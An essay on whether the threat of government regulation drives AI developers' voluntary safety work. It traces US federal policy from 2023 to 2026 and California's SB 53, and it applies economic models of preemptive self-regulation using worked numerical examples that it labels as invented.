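# Does the Threat of Regulation Drive Voluntary AI Safety Effort?

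## Regulatory threat, voluntary effort and the change in United States policy

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do a good deal of safety work that no law requires. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, invite outsiders to attack their systems, and publish some of the results. Economists who study older industries explain this sort of behaviour by arguing that firms restrain themselves because they expect the government to restrain them on worse terms if they don't.

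The best-known version of the idea that the threat of regulation drives voluntary effort comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. Applied to AI, the argument's core prediction is that voluntary safety effort falls when the threat recedes and rises when it returns. The prediction can be checked against events in the United States, where the threat receded in 2025 when the federal government turned against AI safety regulation.

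Regulatory threat here means a company's estimate of the chance of binding rules multiplied by its estimate of what they would cost it. In an invented example, a developer puts the chance of a licensing law at 10 percent and the cost of complying at $500 million. The threat is then $50 million, and a $30 million safety programme that prevented the law would pay for itself. If an election brings in a government hostile to such laws and the developer lowers the chance to 2 percent, the threat falls to $10 million and the programme no longer pays for itself by preventing the law, though it might for other reasons. An unlikely law can be a greater threat than a likely one if it would cost the company much more. Nobody outside the company can observe its estimates, so Maxwell and his co-authors needed a proxy, and for AI the public record of federal policy has to serve as one.

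Voluntary safety effort is spending, testing, disclosure or restraint for safety that no law in force requires, as opposed to compliance effort, which the law does require. Preemptive self-regulation is voluntary effort that a company makes in order to prevent or weaken binding rules. A developer that tests its models because its founders fear the technology, or because corporate customers insist, is making a voluntary effort but not engaging in preemptive self-regulation.

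### How a voluntary practice became a legal duty

The line between voluntary effort and compliance moves, as safety frameworks show. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first from a major AI company, on 19 September 2023, when no American law required one. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and set stricter security and release conditions for each higher level. It also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training more powerful models, or to stop a release, if safeguards fell short (Anthropic, 2023).

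Two years later California made the practice compulsory for the largest companies. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework. The legislators recorded in their findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice. They still wanted a law because some of the reporting was inconsistent or too thin.

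The duty began on 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply on 19 December 2025. Anthropic said much of its new compliance framework had evolved from what it had done since 2023, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the framework as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law.

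Simply counting published frameworks is therefore a misleading way to measure voluntary effort. The count could hold steady from 2024 into 2026 and suggest that developers did not care about the federal change, when by 2026 a state law was keeping the count from falling. A single framework can also be partly required and partly voluntary. California requires a large developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets the developer decide where to set them, so having a framework is now a matter of compliance, while much of its strictness is still voluntary. A framework published less than two weeks before the law takes effect is voluntary only in a technical sense.

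Motive is harder to determine than legal status. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive described policies like the company's own as a prototype for regulation and denied that they were meant to replace it. Amodei hoped that governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes, and California later did roughly this for transparency. The speech seems consistent both with support for regulation and with an attempt to soften it, which is part of what preemptive self-regulation means, since a company that writes the prototype has a say in how strict the eventual rules are.

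### Federal policy from July 2023 to July 2025

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce safety pledges. The companies, listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models (have people attack them in search of harmful behaviour), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. Pledges about particular models covered only future ones more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

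The administration was open about what would follow. In the full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), officials called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. The White House then described the commitments as a bridge to government action, with an executive order in preparation and bipartisan legislation to come. Both announcements raised the regulatory threat, since the government was telling companies to their faces that rules were on the way. (Whether the companies kept the promises is a separate matter, which outside auditors later scored.)

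The executive order followed on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing the most powerful models had to report to the government on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological.

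This was a light obligation. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued testing guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had run, but the reporting clause did not require it to run any. The order also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to recommend to the president ways of regulating the training, release and use of models, including requirements for safety evaluations. The order therefore created a little compliance effort and raised the threat of much more, and federal pressure was probably at its highest point in this period.

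Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 items. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time that the revocation ended the duty to submit safety test results and stopped proposed rulemaking. The revocation ended less than the headlines suggested, because most of the order had told agencies to study things, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* that they had finished that work. The public knew little about how the confidential reporting had gone in practice.

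The core prediction concerns voluntary work. Sending test results to the federal government had been a legal duty, so a developer that stopped on 21 January reduced its compliance effort, which is not evidence for the prediction. If a developer kept sending results, the practice became voluntary again.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a further order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States and directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that policy. The White House justified the order in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) by saying that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. The revocation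 had already removed one set of duties, and the new order lowered the threat of regulation further by showing companies that the administration opposed such duties in general.

In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, which evaluated advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government, which would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center would also guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology policy, judged that the center's primary role was largely unchanged. The renaming removed no binding rule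 on developers, so it lowered the threat of regulation only slightly. But companies could infer that an office whose standards Congress might one day have written into law now had instructions to argue against such laws abroad.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 completed the change in policy. The text, preserved in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), objected that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The objection was to the regulation the order pointed towards, which is close to a definition of regulatory threat. The plan directed agencies to find and repeal federal rules that hindered AI. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not advance theories of liability that would burden AI innovation. The plan therefore reduced the threat from existing law as well as from new law.

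Under the plan, agencies were also to consider a state's regulatory climate before awarding it AI-related funding, although the drafters said they did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, called this another attempt to stop states from regulating. The plan came only weeks after the Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

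Under the plan, CAISI was still to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with the developers, and the defence research agency DARPA was to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. The federal government had stopped threatening regulation but still wanted to examine the models, and a company that hopes for government contracts or goodwill has reason to cooperate. Some voluntary testing could therefore continue even without the threat of federal regulation.

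### What observers predicted

Several people made predictions before the result was known, which makes those predictions more valuable. Between Trump's election and inauguration, a reporter for FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked what would become of the 2023 pledges. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest and predicted that "compliance and safety will be deprioritized under a Trump presidency."

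The first half of that forecast came true within weeks. The second half is ambiguous, because Turner Lee did not say who would do the deprioritizing, and the rest of the answer was about the administration's priorities. It is the core prediction if it refers to companies, but if it refers to the government, it only repeats that the threat would fall. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute was more specific, expecting companies to face much less pressure to disclose what they did about training data and downstream risks. Trivedi also thought the pledges had never been "game-changing", in which case there was less to lose.

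Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at the IAPP, argued by contrast that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered, because the underlying standards were not changing much even if the pledges lapsed.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, stated the core prediction plainly just after the revocation. He told the IAPP that the repeal would embolden companies to pause the adoption of safety measures. He called what followed a "live experiment" on the industry's long-standing claim that it could adopt good governance voluntarily.

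FedScoop approached 16 signatories. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep to the commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building responsibly, but did not confirm that they would keep to the commitments.

### How good a test 2025 provides

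A theory like this is usually hard to test because cause runs both ways. A scandal can raise the threat of regulation and also shame firms into improving, while good behaviour by an industry may reduce the threat. The federal retreat largely avoids this problem because it followed from a change of president, and the quality of companies' safety testing is very unlikely to have caused it. The reversal was also large, and the companies affected had already put many of their promises in writing, which makes before-and-after comparison possible.

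The perceived threat of regulation may have started to fall well before January 2025, though. Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign, so a developer following the polls could already have expected less regulation. Cuts to voluntary safety work in late 2024 might therefore be as much a response to the weaker threat as cuts made the following spring.

A bigger problem is that the threat fell only at the federal level. California's legislators introduced the bill that became SB 53 on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the revocation, and the European Union's AI Act was already law. A developer that sells everywhere would have seen part of the threat shrink while other parts stayed the same or grew, so the theory could still be right even if that developer's safety effort did not fall.

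Competition, capabilities and revenue were all rising at the same time, and they affect safety effort in different ways. The day after the revocation, Trump promoted Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and the power to run them. Rivalry on that scale gives every developer a reason to shorten its testing, whoever is president. Anthropic made a similar point when it welcomed the California law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. Competition alone could therefore explain a decline in effort during 2025. But more capable models need more testing, and higher revenue pays for larger safety teams, so total effort could rise even as the regulatory motive weakened.

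There is also no clean comparison group, because the federal change affected every American frontier developer at the same time. The best evidence that regulatory threat had driven voluntary effort would be developers cutting the practices that only the federal government had been likely to require, while keeping those that California or the European Union might still require. Changes in total spending or in the number of published documents would be much weaker evidence.

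The prediction also covers what happens when the threat of regulation returns, and there is now an example of that too. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that CIO Dive called a "striking about-face". However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order expanded voluntary oversight and did not introduce licensing.

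## The economic model of firms that act early to head off regulation

The core prediction comes from economic models of polluting firms. Maxwell and colleagues studied firms that clean up voluntarily so that the public won't campaign for a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) studies firms that accept a regulator's offer because the legislature might otherwise impose something worse. Neither model requires the firm to care about pollution.

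Some cleanup pays for itself by saving materials or pleasing customers, so firms would do it regardless of government policy. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, therefore measure effort from the point where a firm has used up every profitable opportunity. The worked examples below do the same, so each unit of effort in them is a net cost to the firm.

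### How a firm keeps its critics from organising

Maxwell and his co-authors describe a game with three stages. First, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution to remove voluntarily. Then consumers, who buy the product but dislike the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines how much more pollution the law makes the firms remove. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods, at a higher cost the more pollution they have removed.

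In the model, consumers face a fixed cost of entering politics, because before they can lobby they have to find out how the pollution affects them, work out which policies would help, and agree on a strategy. The model sets firms' organising costs at zero, because an industry has few members and each can easily estimate what a rule would cost it.

Economists solve such a game by working backwards from the last stage. A firm can estimate what law would follow if consumers organised and what organising would cost them. It can then calculate how much voluntary abatement would leave consumers indifferent between campaigning and staying out of politics. The firm does exactly that much, because consumers would organise if it did less, and doing more would cost the firm money without changing their decision.

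In a simplified example with invented numbers, the law always brings total abatement to 10 units if consumers organise, and each unit is worth 10 to consumers as a group. Organising against a firm that has done nothing gains them 100, so they do it if organising costs 40. But if the firm has already removed 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth 40, which just covers the cost of organising. The firm therefore volunteers 6 units. If organising costs 80, the firm needs to volunteer only 2 units to prevent a campaign, because the remaining 8 are worth 80 to consumers. If organising costs 100 or more, consumers wouldn't organise even against a firm that had done nothing, so the firm volunteers nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call consumers in this position "blockaded".

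The pollution is equally harmful in all three cases, and consumers dislike it equally, but the cost of organising against it differs. In the model, the firm's effort falls as that cost rises, because the firm has to match what its critics could gain by going to the government, minus the cost of organising.

Voluntary abatement deters consumers from organising to seek regulation much as an established company deters rivals from entering its market. The company normally does this by making entry less profitable, whereas abatement makes consumers better off even if they organise. It deters them only because it benefits them more if they don't.

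### What the full model adds

The example assumed that the law always ends up at 10 units, whatever the firm has done beforehand. In the full model the firm's voluntary effort also changes the law. A firm that has already removed a good deal of pollution finds each further unit more expensive, so it lobbies harder against additional requirements. Consumers have less left to gain, so they lobby less. The legal requirement shrinks, but by less than one unit for each unit volunteered, and total abatement therefore ends up higher than it would have been if the firm had done nothing first. (This holds as long as one side's lobbying doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's is.)

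Suppose each voluntary unit takes only half a unit off what the law would add. If the firm volunteers 4 units, a campaign would now add 8 more instead of 6. This makes organising a campaign more attractive, so the firm has to volunteer more to prevent one.

| Cost of organising | Voluntary units if the law always brings the total to 10 | Voluntary units if each takes half a unit off the legal requirement |
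|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0 (the law passes and requires 10) |
| 60 | 4 | 8 |
| 80 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The top row of the last column shows that, surprisingly, the firm would have to volunteer 12 units to prevent a campaign that costs only 40, which is more than the 10 the law would require if it had done nothing. Unless lobbying is very expensive for the firm, it is better off doing nothing and accepting the law. Maxwell and colleagues show more generally that when organising is cheap enough, preemption may become too expensive and voluntary effort can suddenly drop to zero. They suggest this may have happened with toxic chemicals in states with very strong conservation lobbies, such as California.

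The core prediction that voluntary effort rises with the threat of regulation holds only up to a point. Past that point, voluntary effort can collapse because the firm has concluded that regulation is coming whatever it does. Total safety work need not fall, since compliance work replaces the voluntary effort. But someone who looked only at voluntary effort could mistake the decline for a sign that the threat had gone away, when regulation had become almost certain.

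If consumers are going to organise regardless, early abatement lowers the firm's profits in this model, even though it also reduces how much further abatement the law will require. The firm therefore either abates enough voluntarily to stop the campaign or does not abate early at all. In the model, a company has no reason to act early if a law is already on its way and the company expects only to soften it.

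### A deal backed by the threat of legislation

Segerson and Miceli instead model a regulator that proposes a level of abatement to a firm. If the firm accepts, it carries out the deal and faces no further requirements. If it refuses, the legislature imposes a mandatory level with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The firm therefore compares the certain cost of the deal with the regulatory threat, which is p times the cost of the law. It will not agree to a deal that costs more than the threat.

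In another invented example, removing *a* units voluntarily costs the firm *a* squared. The law would require 10 units and cost the firm 125, which is 1.25 times the voluntary cost, because mandatory rules often dictate the method as well as the outcome. If p is 0.6, the expected cost of the law is 75, and the firm accepts any deal up to about 8.7 units, since 8.7 squared is roughly 75. If p is 0.2, the expected cost is 25 and the limit is 5 units. If p is 0.05, the limit is 2.5 units.

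Effort falls more slowly than the threat. When p drops by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2, the most effort the firm will accept drops by only about two-fifths. When p falls to a twelfth of its original value, the firm still accepts more than a quarter of what it accepted before. This happens because the first units of effort are cheap and the later ones are expensive, which is probably true of most safety work too. If the model applies to AI developers, a large fall in the threat should make them drop their most expensive voluntary practices first and keep many of the cheap ones.

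The regulator also has a lowest level it will accept. Suppose each unit is worth 25 to society and the regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefits. The law would then bring 250 in benefits and 125 in costs, for a net value of 125. At a p of 0.2, waiting for the legislature is worth a fifth of that, or 25. A deal for about 1 unit is worth roughly the same, because the first unit brings 25 in benefits and costs the firm only 1. Any level between about 1 and 5 units therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as refusing.

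Segerson and Miceli proved that with a single firm a mutually beneficial deal always exists. In their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, they also found that a higher p generally raises the level agreed, and that the best level for society can be attained if p is high enough, although this is not guaranteed. It cannot be attained in the example above, because the best level for society at the voluntary cost would be 12.5 units, and even a firm certain of legislation would accept no more than about 11.2.

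With several firms, each may prefer to leave the effort to the others, and a deal becomes less likely.

### Who gains from preemption

Maxwell and colleagues found that when preemption happens, it leaves both firms and consumers better off than if the firms had volunteered nothing and consumers had fought for a law. Firms wouldn't volunteer unless they gained from it. Consumers also gain, even though they may get less abatement than the law would have given them. In the table, when organising costs 60, a law passed against a firm that had done nothing would be worth 100 minus 60, or 40, to consumers. In the version where each voluntary unit takes only half a unit off the law, the firm has to volunteer 8 units, worth 80 to consumers. In the simpler version, the firm volunteers 4 units, worth 40 to consumers, and keeps the whole benefit of avoiding the fight. The consumers' gain therefore depends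 on early effort strengthening their position if they do fight.

This is a comparison with the law that consumers could actually have won, which the same paper shows would require less abatement than is best for society. Consumers usually far outnumber firms, so each has more reason to leave the lobbying to others. The side that spends more on lobbying also gets less for each additional dollar. Both effects work against consumers. Preemption can therefore be better than the law it replaces and still leave too much pollution.

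If each unit costs the firm 8 in the simpler version, where organising costs 80, getting the law passed would bring benefits of 100 but cost the organisers 80 and the firm 80, a net loss of 60 overall. The 2 units the firm volunteers instead bring a net gain of 4. A disinterested government that imposed all 10 units without anyone having to organise would bring a net gain of 20. Someone who takes the political system as given will compare preemption with the organised campaign and see a saving of 64, while someone who thinks the government could have acted unprompted will compare it with that outcome and see a loss of 16. Much of the disagreement over whether self-regulation is a public service or a way of dodging regulation seems to be about which comparison to make.

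Maxwell and colleagues conclude that subsidising consumer groups can help when those groups would otherwise be too weak to threaten firms with regulation. But if the subsidy makes organising too cheap, firms may give up on preempting regulation, and consumers then have to pay for a political fight they could have avoided.

The threat of regulation sets the range of possible negotiated deals, and bargaining power determines where in that range the deal falls. In the earlier example with a p of 0.2, a regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets 5 units, worth 100 to society after costs. If the firm makes the offer under the same threat, society gets about 1 unit, worth 25, which is what it would have expected from waiting.

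Fleckinger and Glachant put the two kinds of voluntary action into one model, in which the firm can act alone before any negotiation begins. They also dropped the assumption that the probability of legislation, p, is fixed. To get a law passed, their regulator has to produce evidence and make the case to legislators, and it puts less effort into this if the firm has already cleaned up somewhat. In their model, early action always lowers p.

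Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of abatement is still worth 25, that *a* units cost the firm 1.25 times *a* squared whether it acts voluntarily or not, and that reaching a probability p of legislation costs the regulator 125 times p squared. If the firm does nothing, the regulator raises p to 50 percent. If the firm first volunteers about 3.5 units, the amount that minimizes its expected cost, the regulator stops at 21 percent. When legislation is the regulator's only tool, this early action raises society's expected net benefit from 31 to 78, because some abatement is now certain and the regulator spends less on politics. But a regulator who can negotiate, and who holds all the bargaining power, could have got a deal worth 114 from a firm that had done nothing. After the early action, the best deal is worth only 100 because the threat of legislation is weaker.

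With the same numbers, the effect of banning such deals depends on who holds the bargaining power, which is why Fleckinger and Glachant don't simply recommend a ban. If the firm holds all the power, it volunteers nothing at first and then negotiates a deal worth only 31 to society, so a ban would help by leaving the firm to face the legislature. If the regulator holds the power, a ban would lose 22 of the 100.

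Other models differ on how good the deals are. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, an environmental lobby and an industry lobby compete to influence the probability of a law, and a deal that improves on the law always emerges. Such deals usually aren't legally binding, however. Glachant (2004) took this into account and found that they never reach the best level for society and beat the law only in some cases. The more optimistic results seem to depend partly on the assumption that the firm keeps its word.

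### Who would organise against an AI developer

No group in frontier AI neatly matches the consumers in the economic model. The people who might suffer in a catastrophe mostly aren't the developer's customers, and they are far more numerous and scattered than the neighbours of a chemical plant. In practice, advocacy groups and a few legislators would have to do the organising. That work includes learning what AI systems can do, drafting a rule that would help, and getting it through a legislature.

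A model of legislators who decide for themselves whether to act may therefore fit AI better than one of consumers. *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) builds on such a model by Glazer and McMillan, in which a monopolist holds its price down to avoid regulation. Each legislator weighs the public benefit of regulating against the cost of writing and promoting a bill, and hopes a colleague will do it instead. With two legislators, a benefit of 40 and a cost of 20, the chance that at least one proposes a bill is 75 percent. If the cost rises to 30, the chance falls to 44 percent. The firm can also lower the chance by behaving better, which reduces the benefit of regulating.

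In this model, the federal retreat of 2025 mainly raised the cost of organising. Anyone who wanted a federal safety law now had to get it past a hostile administration, though the change of president didn't make AI safer or the public less worried. In the first example, the retreat is like raising the cost from 40 to 80, which cuts voluntary effort from 6 units to 2. But if campaigners can get an equally demanding state law at a cost of 40, the firm still has to volunteer 6 units, because its effort depends on the lowest-cost route to a rule that would bind it.

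### What the rule would cost and what the government offers

A factory's cost of complying with a regulation is mostly the cost of equipment. A frontier AI developer would also have to account for delayed releases, disclosure of information it would rather keep from competitors, and perhaps new liability. A licensing system that delayed a model's release for months could cost the developer far more than all the testing it required.

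The models also assume that obeying a law costs at least as much as acting voluntarily. That may not hold when a law copies what companies already do, as California's largely did. Obeying a law can even cost less for a developer that wants to be cautious but fears losing business to less careful competitors, because the law would bind them too. Binding rules would partly benefit such a company, so it would gain little if they became less likely.

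The White House pledges of 2023 resemble Segerson and Miceli's deal in that the government proposed terms while legislation remained possible. But in that kind of deal the government normally gives something in return, such as a promise not to legislate if the firm cooperates, and the Biden administration told the companies to expect binding rules. If the companies had taken this as a certainty, neither model would explain why they signed. They may have thought that good behaviour would make a law less likely, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, or they may have had other reasons.

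Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, allows for some of those other reasons. In her framework, a firm adds up the extra sales, the goodwill, any subsidy and the reduction in expected damages that a safety measure would bring, and compares the result with what it expects if it waits. For example, a safety programme might cost an AI developer $30 million if the company designs it and $45 million if the government does. The programme would raise revenue by $10 million and save an expected $5 million by cutting the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The developer would therefore lose $15 million by volunteering and $30 million if forced, so it would volunteer only if it thought regulation was at least 50 percent likely.

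If that probability fell from 60 to 40 percent, the company would end the programme. A fall from 40 to 20 percent would have no effect, because the company would not have been running the programme at 40 percent. If the programme raised revenue by $30 million, the company would run it whatever the government intended. Two developers could therefore respond differently to the same federal retreat from regulation, and one that maintained its effort may have done so because its customers were paying for it.

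### What counts as a unit of effort

Maxwell and colleagues could measure toxic releases by weight, but AI safety has no comparable unit. A developer can hire more safety researchers, test a model for longer, protect its weights better or delay a release, and there is no agreed way to add these together. Some measures also have opposing effects. Publishing test results may reassure the public and so reduce the demand for a law, but it also makes it easier for critics to organise, because it gives them information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves. A developer concerned only with avoiding regulation would therefore prefer safety work that reassures the public without giving critics useful information.

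The model also differs from the AI case in how easily a firm can reverse its effort. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that voluntary abatement is binding, for example because it is built into a firm's production technology. A factory that installed cleaner equipment to prevent a law wouldn't usually remove it once the threat had passed. Strictly, then, their model compares firms facing high and low threats, not one firm whose threat falls after it has acted. The core prediction needs the extra assumption that effort is reversible. This is reasonable for much AI safety work, since a company can quickly rewrite a policy and must decide afresh how much to test each new model. It is less reasonable for security systems a company has already paid for. A response to the federal retreat should therefore appear in written promises and the testing of new models before it appears in past investments.

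### Uncertain risks and effort that outsiders cannot see

The worked examples assumed that everyone knew a unit of effort was worth 10. For effort against an AI catastrophe the value is unknown, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely the catastrophe is or how much a given test reduces the chance. In these models the firm responds to the value its critics put on a unit, whether or not they are right. If they think each unit is worth only 4, a law requiring 10 units seems worth 40 to them. With an organising cost of 40, they gain nothing by campaigning for it, so the firm can do nothing, even if the true value of a unit is 10 or 1,000. If a frightening incident then raises the perceived value to 20, the firm has to volunteer 8 units to head off the law. The threat of regulation can therefore rise or fall sharply with the news while the actual danger stays the same.

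Developers can underestimate the danger too. In Segerson's analysis of food, firms that don't know about a hazard have no reason to spend money on preventing it, and even well-informed firms spend too little when consumers are unaware of it and the firms expect to pay only part of the damages. She notes that a company with limited assets may be unable to pay what it owes. This problem is much bigger for AI than for food, because a catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay, and developers ignore the damages they couldn't pay when deciding how much to spend on safety.

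The difficulty of observing safety effort is probably the most serious problem with applying the model to AI. In the second stage of Maxwell and colleagues' game, consumers see what the firms have done and then decide whether to enter politics. If they can't see the effort, it can't persuade them to stay out, and a firm that cares only about preemption has no reason to make it. Segerson draws on a distinction between goods whose safety buyers can judge by inspection or experience and "credence goods", whose safety they can't judge even after repeated use. A person can use a chatbot every day for a year without learning whether its developer properly tested whether it could help with biological weapons. Segerson concludes that adequate protection for credence goods probably needs some form of government involvement, and that a government relying on a threat must be ready to carry it out.

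Regulators face a similar difficulty with pollution that seeps off farmland, because they can't easily trace it to a particular farm. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed letting farmers try to meet an environmental goal voluntarily, and taxing them based on the total pollution in the water if they miss it. The regulator then doesn't have to monitor each farm. But a regulator can sample a river every month, and there is no equivalent measurement for catastrophic AI risk. Years without a catastrophe could mean that developers were careful, or that they were careless and the danger was small or hadn't yet arrived.

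So outsiders have to judge the effort itself, mostly from what developers choose to publish. This should make preemptive self-regulation favour things outsiders can see, such as published frameworks, public pledges and announced testing partnerships. It also allows signalling, where a company does something visible to suggest that its unseen work is good. Internal work that no legislator or campaigner could hear about must have another motive, so a weaker threat of regulation gives a company no direct reason to cut it.

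## Models in which safety effort does not follow the threat

The basic models mostly describe one government facing one firm, or an industry whose members all behave alike, and they assume that firms prefer not to be regulated. Frontier AI has several developers and several governments, and some developers may want regulation. In models that include these features, a fall in the regulatory threat can leave voluntary effort unchanged or increase it.

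### Leaving the effort to others

If voluntary effort prevents a law, every developer escapes the law, including those that did nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether self-regulation can survive this incentive to free-ride. In their model, a regulator sets a pollution target for a whole industry and taxes every firm if the industry misses it. The firms that take part share the necessary cuts equally, and any of them can drop out.

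In a made-up example, three identical AI developers must do a total of 12 units of safety work to prevent a law that would cost each of them 50. Doing *a* units costs a developer *a*².

| Developers sharing the work | Units each one does | Cost to each participant | Cost to each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 | (none stay out) |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | (none take part) | 50, because the law passes |

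If all three take part, any one of them can save 16 by leaving, because the other two will still pay 36 each to avoid a cost of 50. If a second developer left, the last would accept the law rather than pay 144, so those two stay. Two developers therefore do the work, and the third benefits without paying. Dawson and Segerson prove that a stable arrangement of this kind always exists in their model, with just enough participants to make taking part worthwhile. The industry still meets the target, but free-riding raises the total cost, in this example from 48 to 72. Doing nothing can also be stable, since no developer would start alone.

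If the expected cost of the law in this example falls from 50 to 30, two developers will no longer pay 36 each, but three will pay 16 each. The free-rider may then join, which keeps total effort at 12. If the threat falls below 16, the arrangement collapses and effort drops straight to zero. Someone counting participants could therefore see self-regulation spread as the threat weakened, then vanish after a further small drop.

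The model assumes that every firm knows the target. The Biden administration never told AI developers how much voluntary work would be enough to prevent a law, so none of them could tell whether its contribution was decisive. That uncertainty probably makes staying out more tempting. The model also treats firms as identical, so it can't predict which ones will free-ride. Dawson and Segerson quote a European survey that found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association made the agreement. By analogy, smaller AI developers might leave the work to the largest ones.

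### Showing a regulator what compliance costs

Regulators rarely know what a rule would cost each company, but they can learn something about this from voluntary effort. Suppose a future regulator might be lenient with developers that would find strict rules expensive. Leniency would save a high-cost developer 60 and a low-cost developer 15, while a modest voluntary programme would cost them 30 and 20 respectively. Only the high-cost developer gains by running the programme, so the regulator can infer that a developer running it has high costs. In this model, the companies that find safety work hardest may be the ones that volunteer. Their performance may also get worse when regulation arrives, because they have already secured leniency.

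A company that can clean up cheaply has a reason to do less than it could. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, argue that firms' voluntary actions affect the threat of regulation as well as respond to it. A firm that cleans up a great deal makes a law less likely, but it also reveals that cleaning up is cheap for it. If the law passes anyway, the regulator may demand more from that firm than from its competitors. As 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”* explains, regulators can vary inspections, fines, waivers and reporting requirements from one company to another. The cautious course is to do about as much as other firms, which reduces the risk of a law only a little but preserves the chance of lenient treatment.

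California's law gives AI developers a more direct reason for caution, because a company that writes a stricter framework binds itself, but not its competitors, to a stricter legal duty.

Two developers that see the same threat could therefore respond to the federal retreat in opposite ways. The high-cost developer no longer has a regulator to impress, so it cuts back on safety work. The low-cost developer runs less risk of becoming a target, so it can do safety work it had been avoiding, if customers or its own staff want it done.

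### Inviting rules that cost competitors more

A company may want regulation if it can comply more cheaply than its competitors. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, describes two competing firms and a government that should regulate only if compliance is cheap. The government doesn't know the cost and is too pessimistic about it to regulate without further evidence. The firm that is better at using the clean technology adopts it early, which leads the government to conclude that compliance is cheap. The government then regulates, and the competitor has to adopt the technology at greater expense.

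In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled so that each firm starts with a profit of 100, the better-placed firm can use the clean technology at no extra cost, so it loses nothing by volunteering. Once the law applies to both firms, its profit rises to 156 and its competitor's falls to 25.

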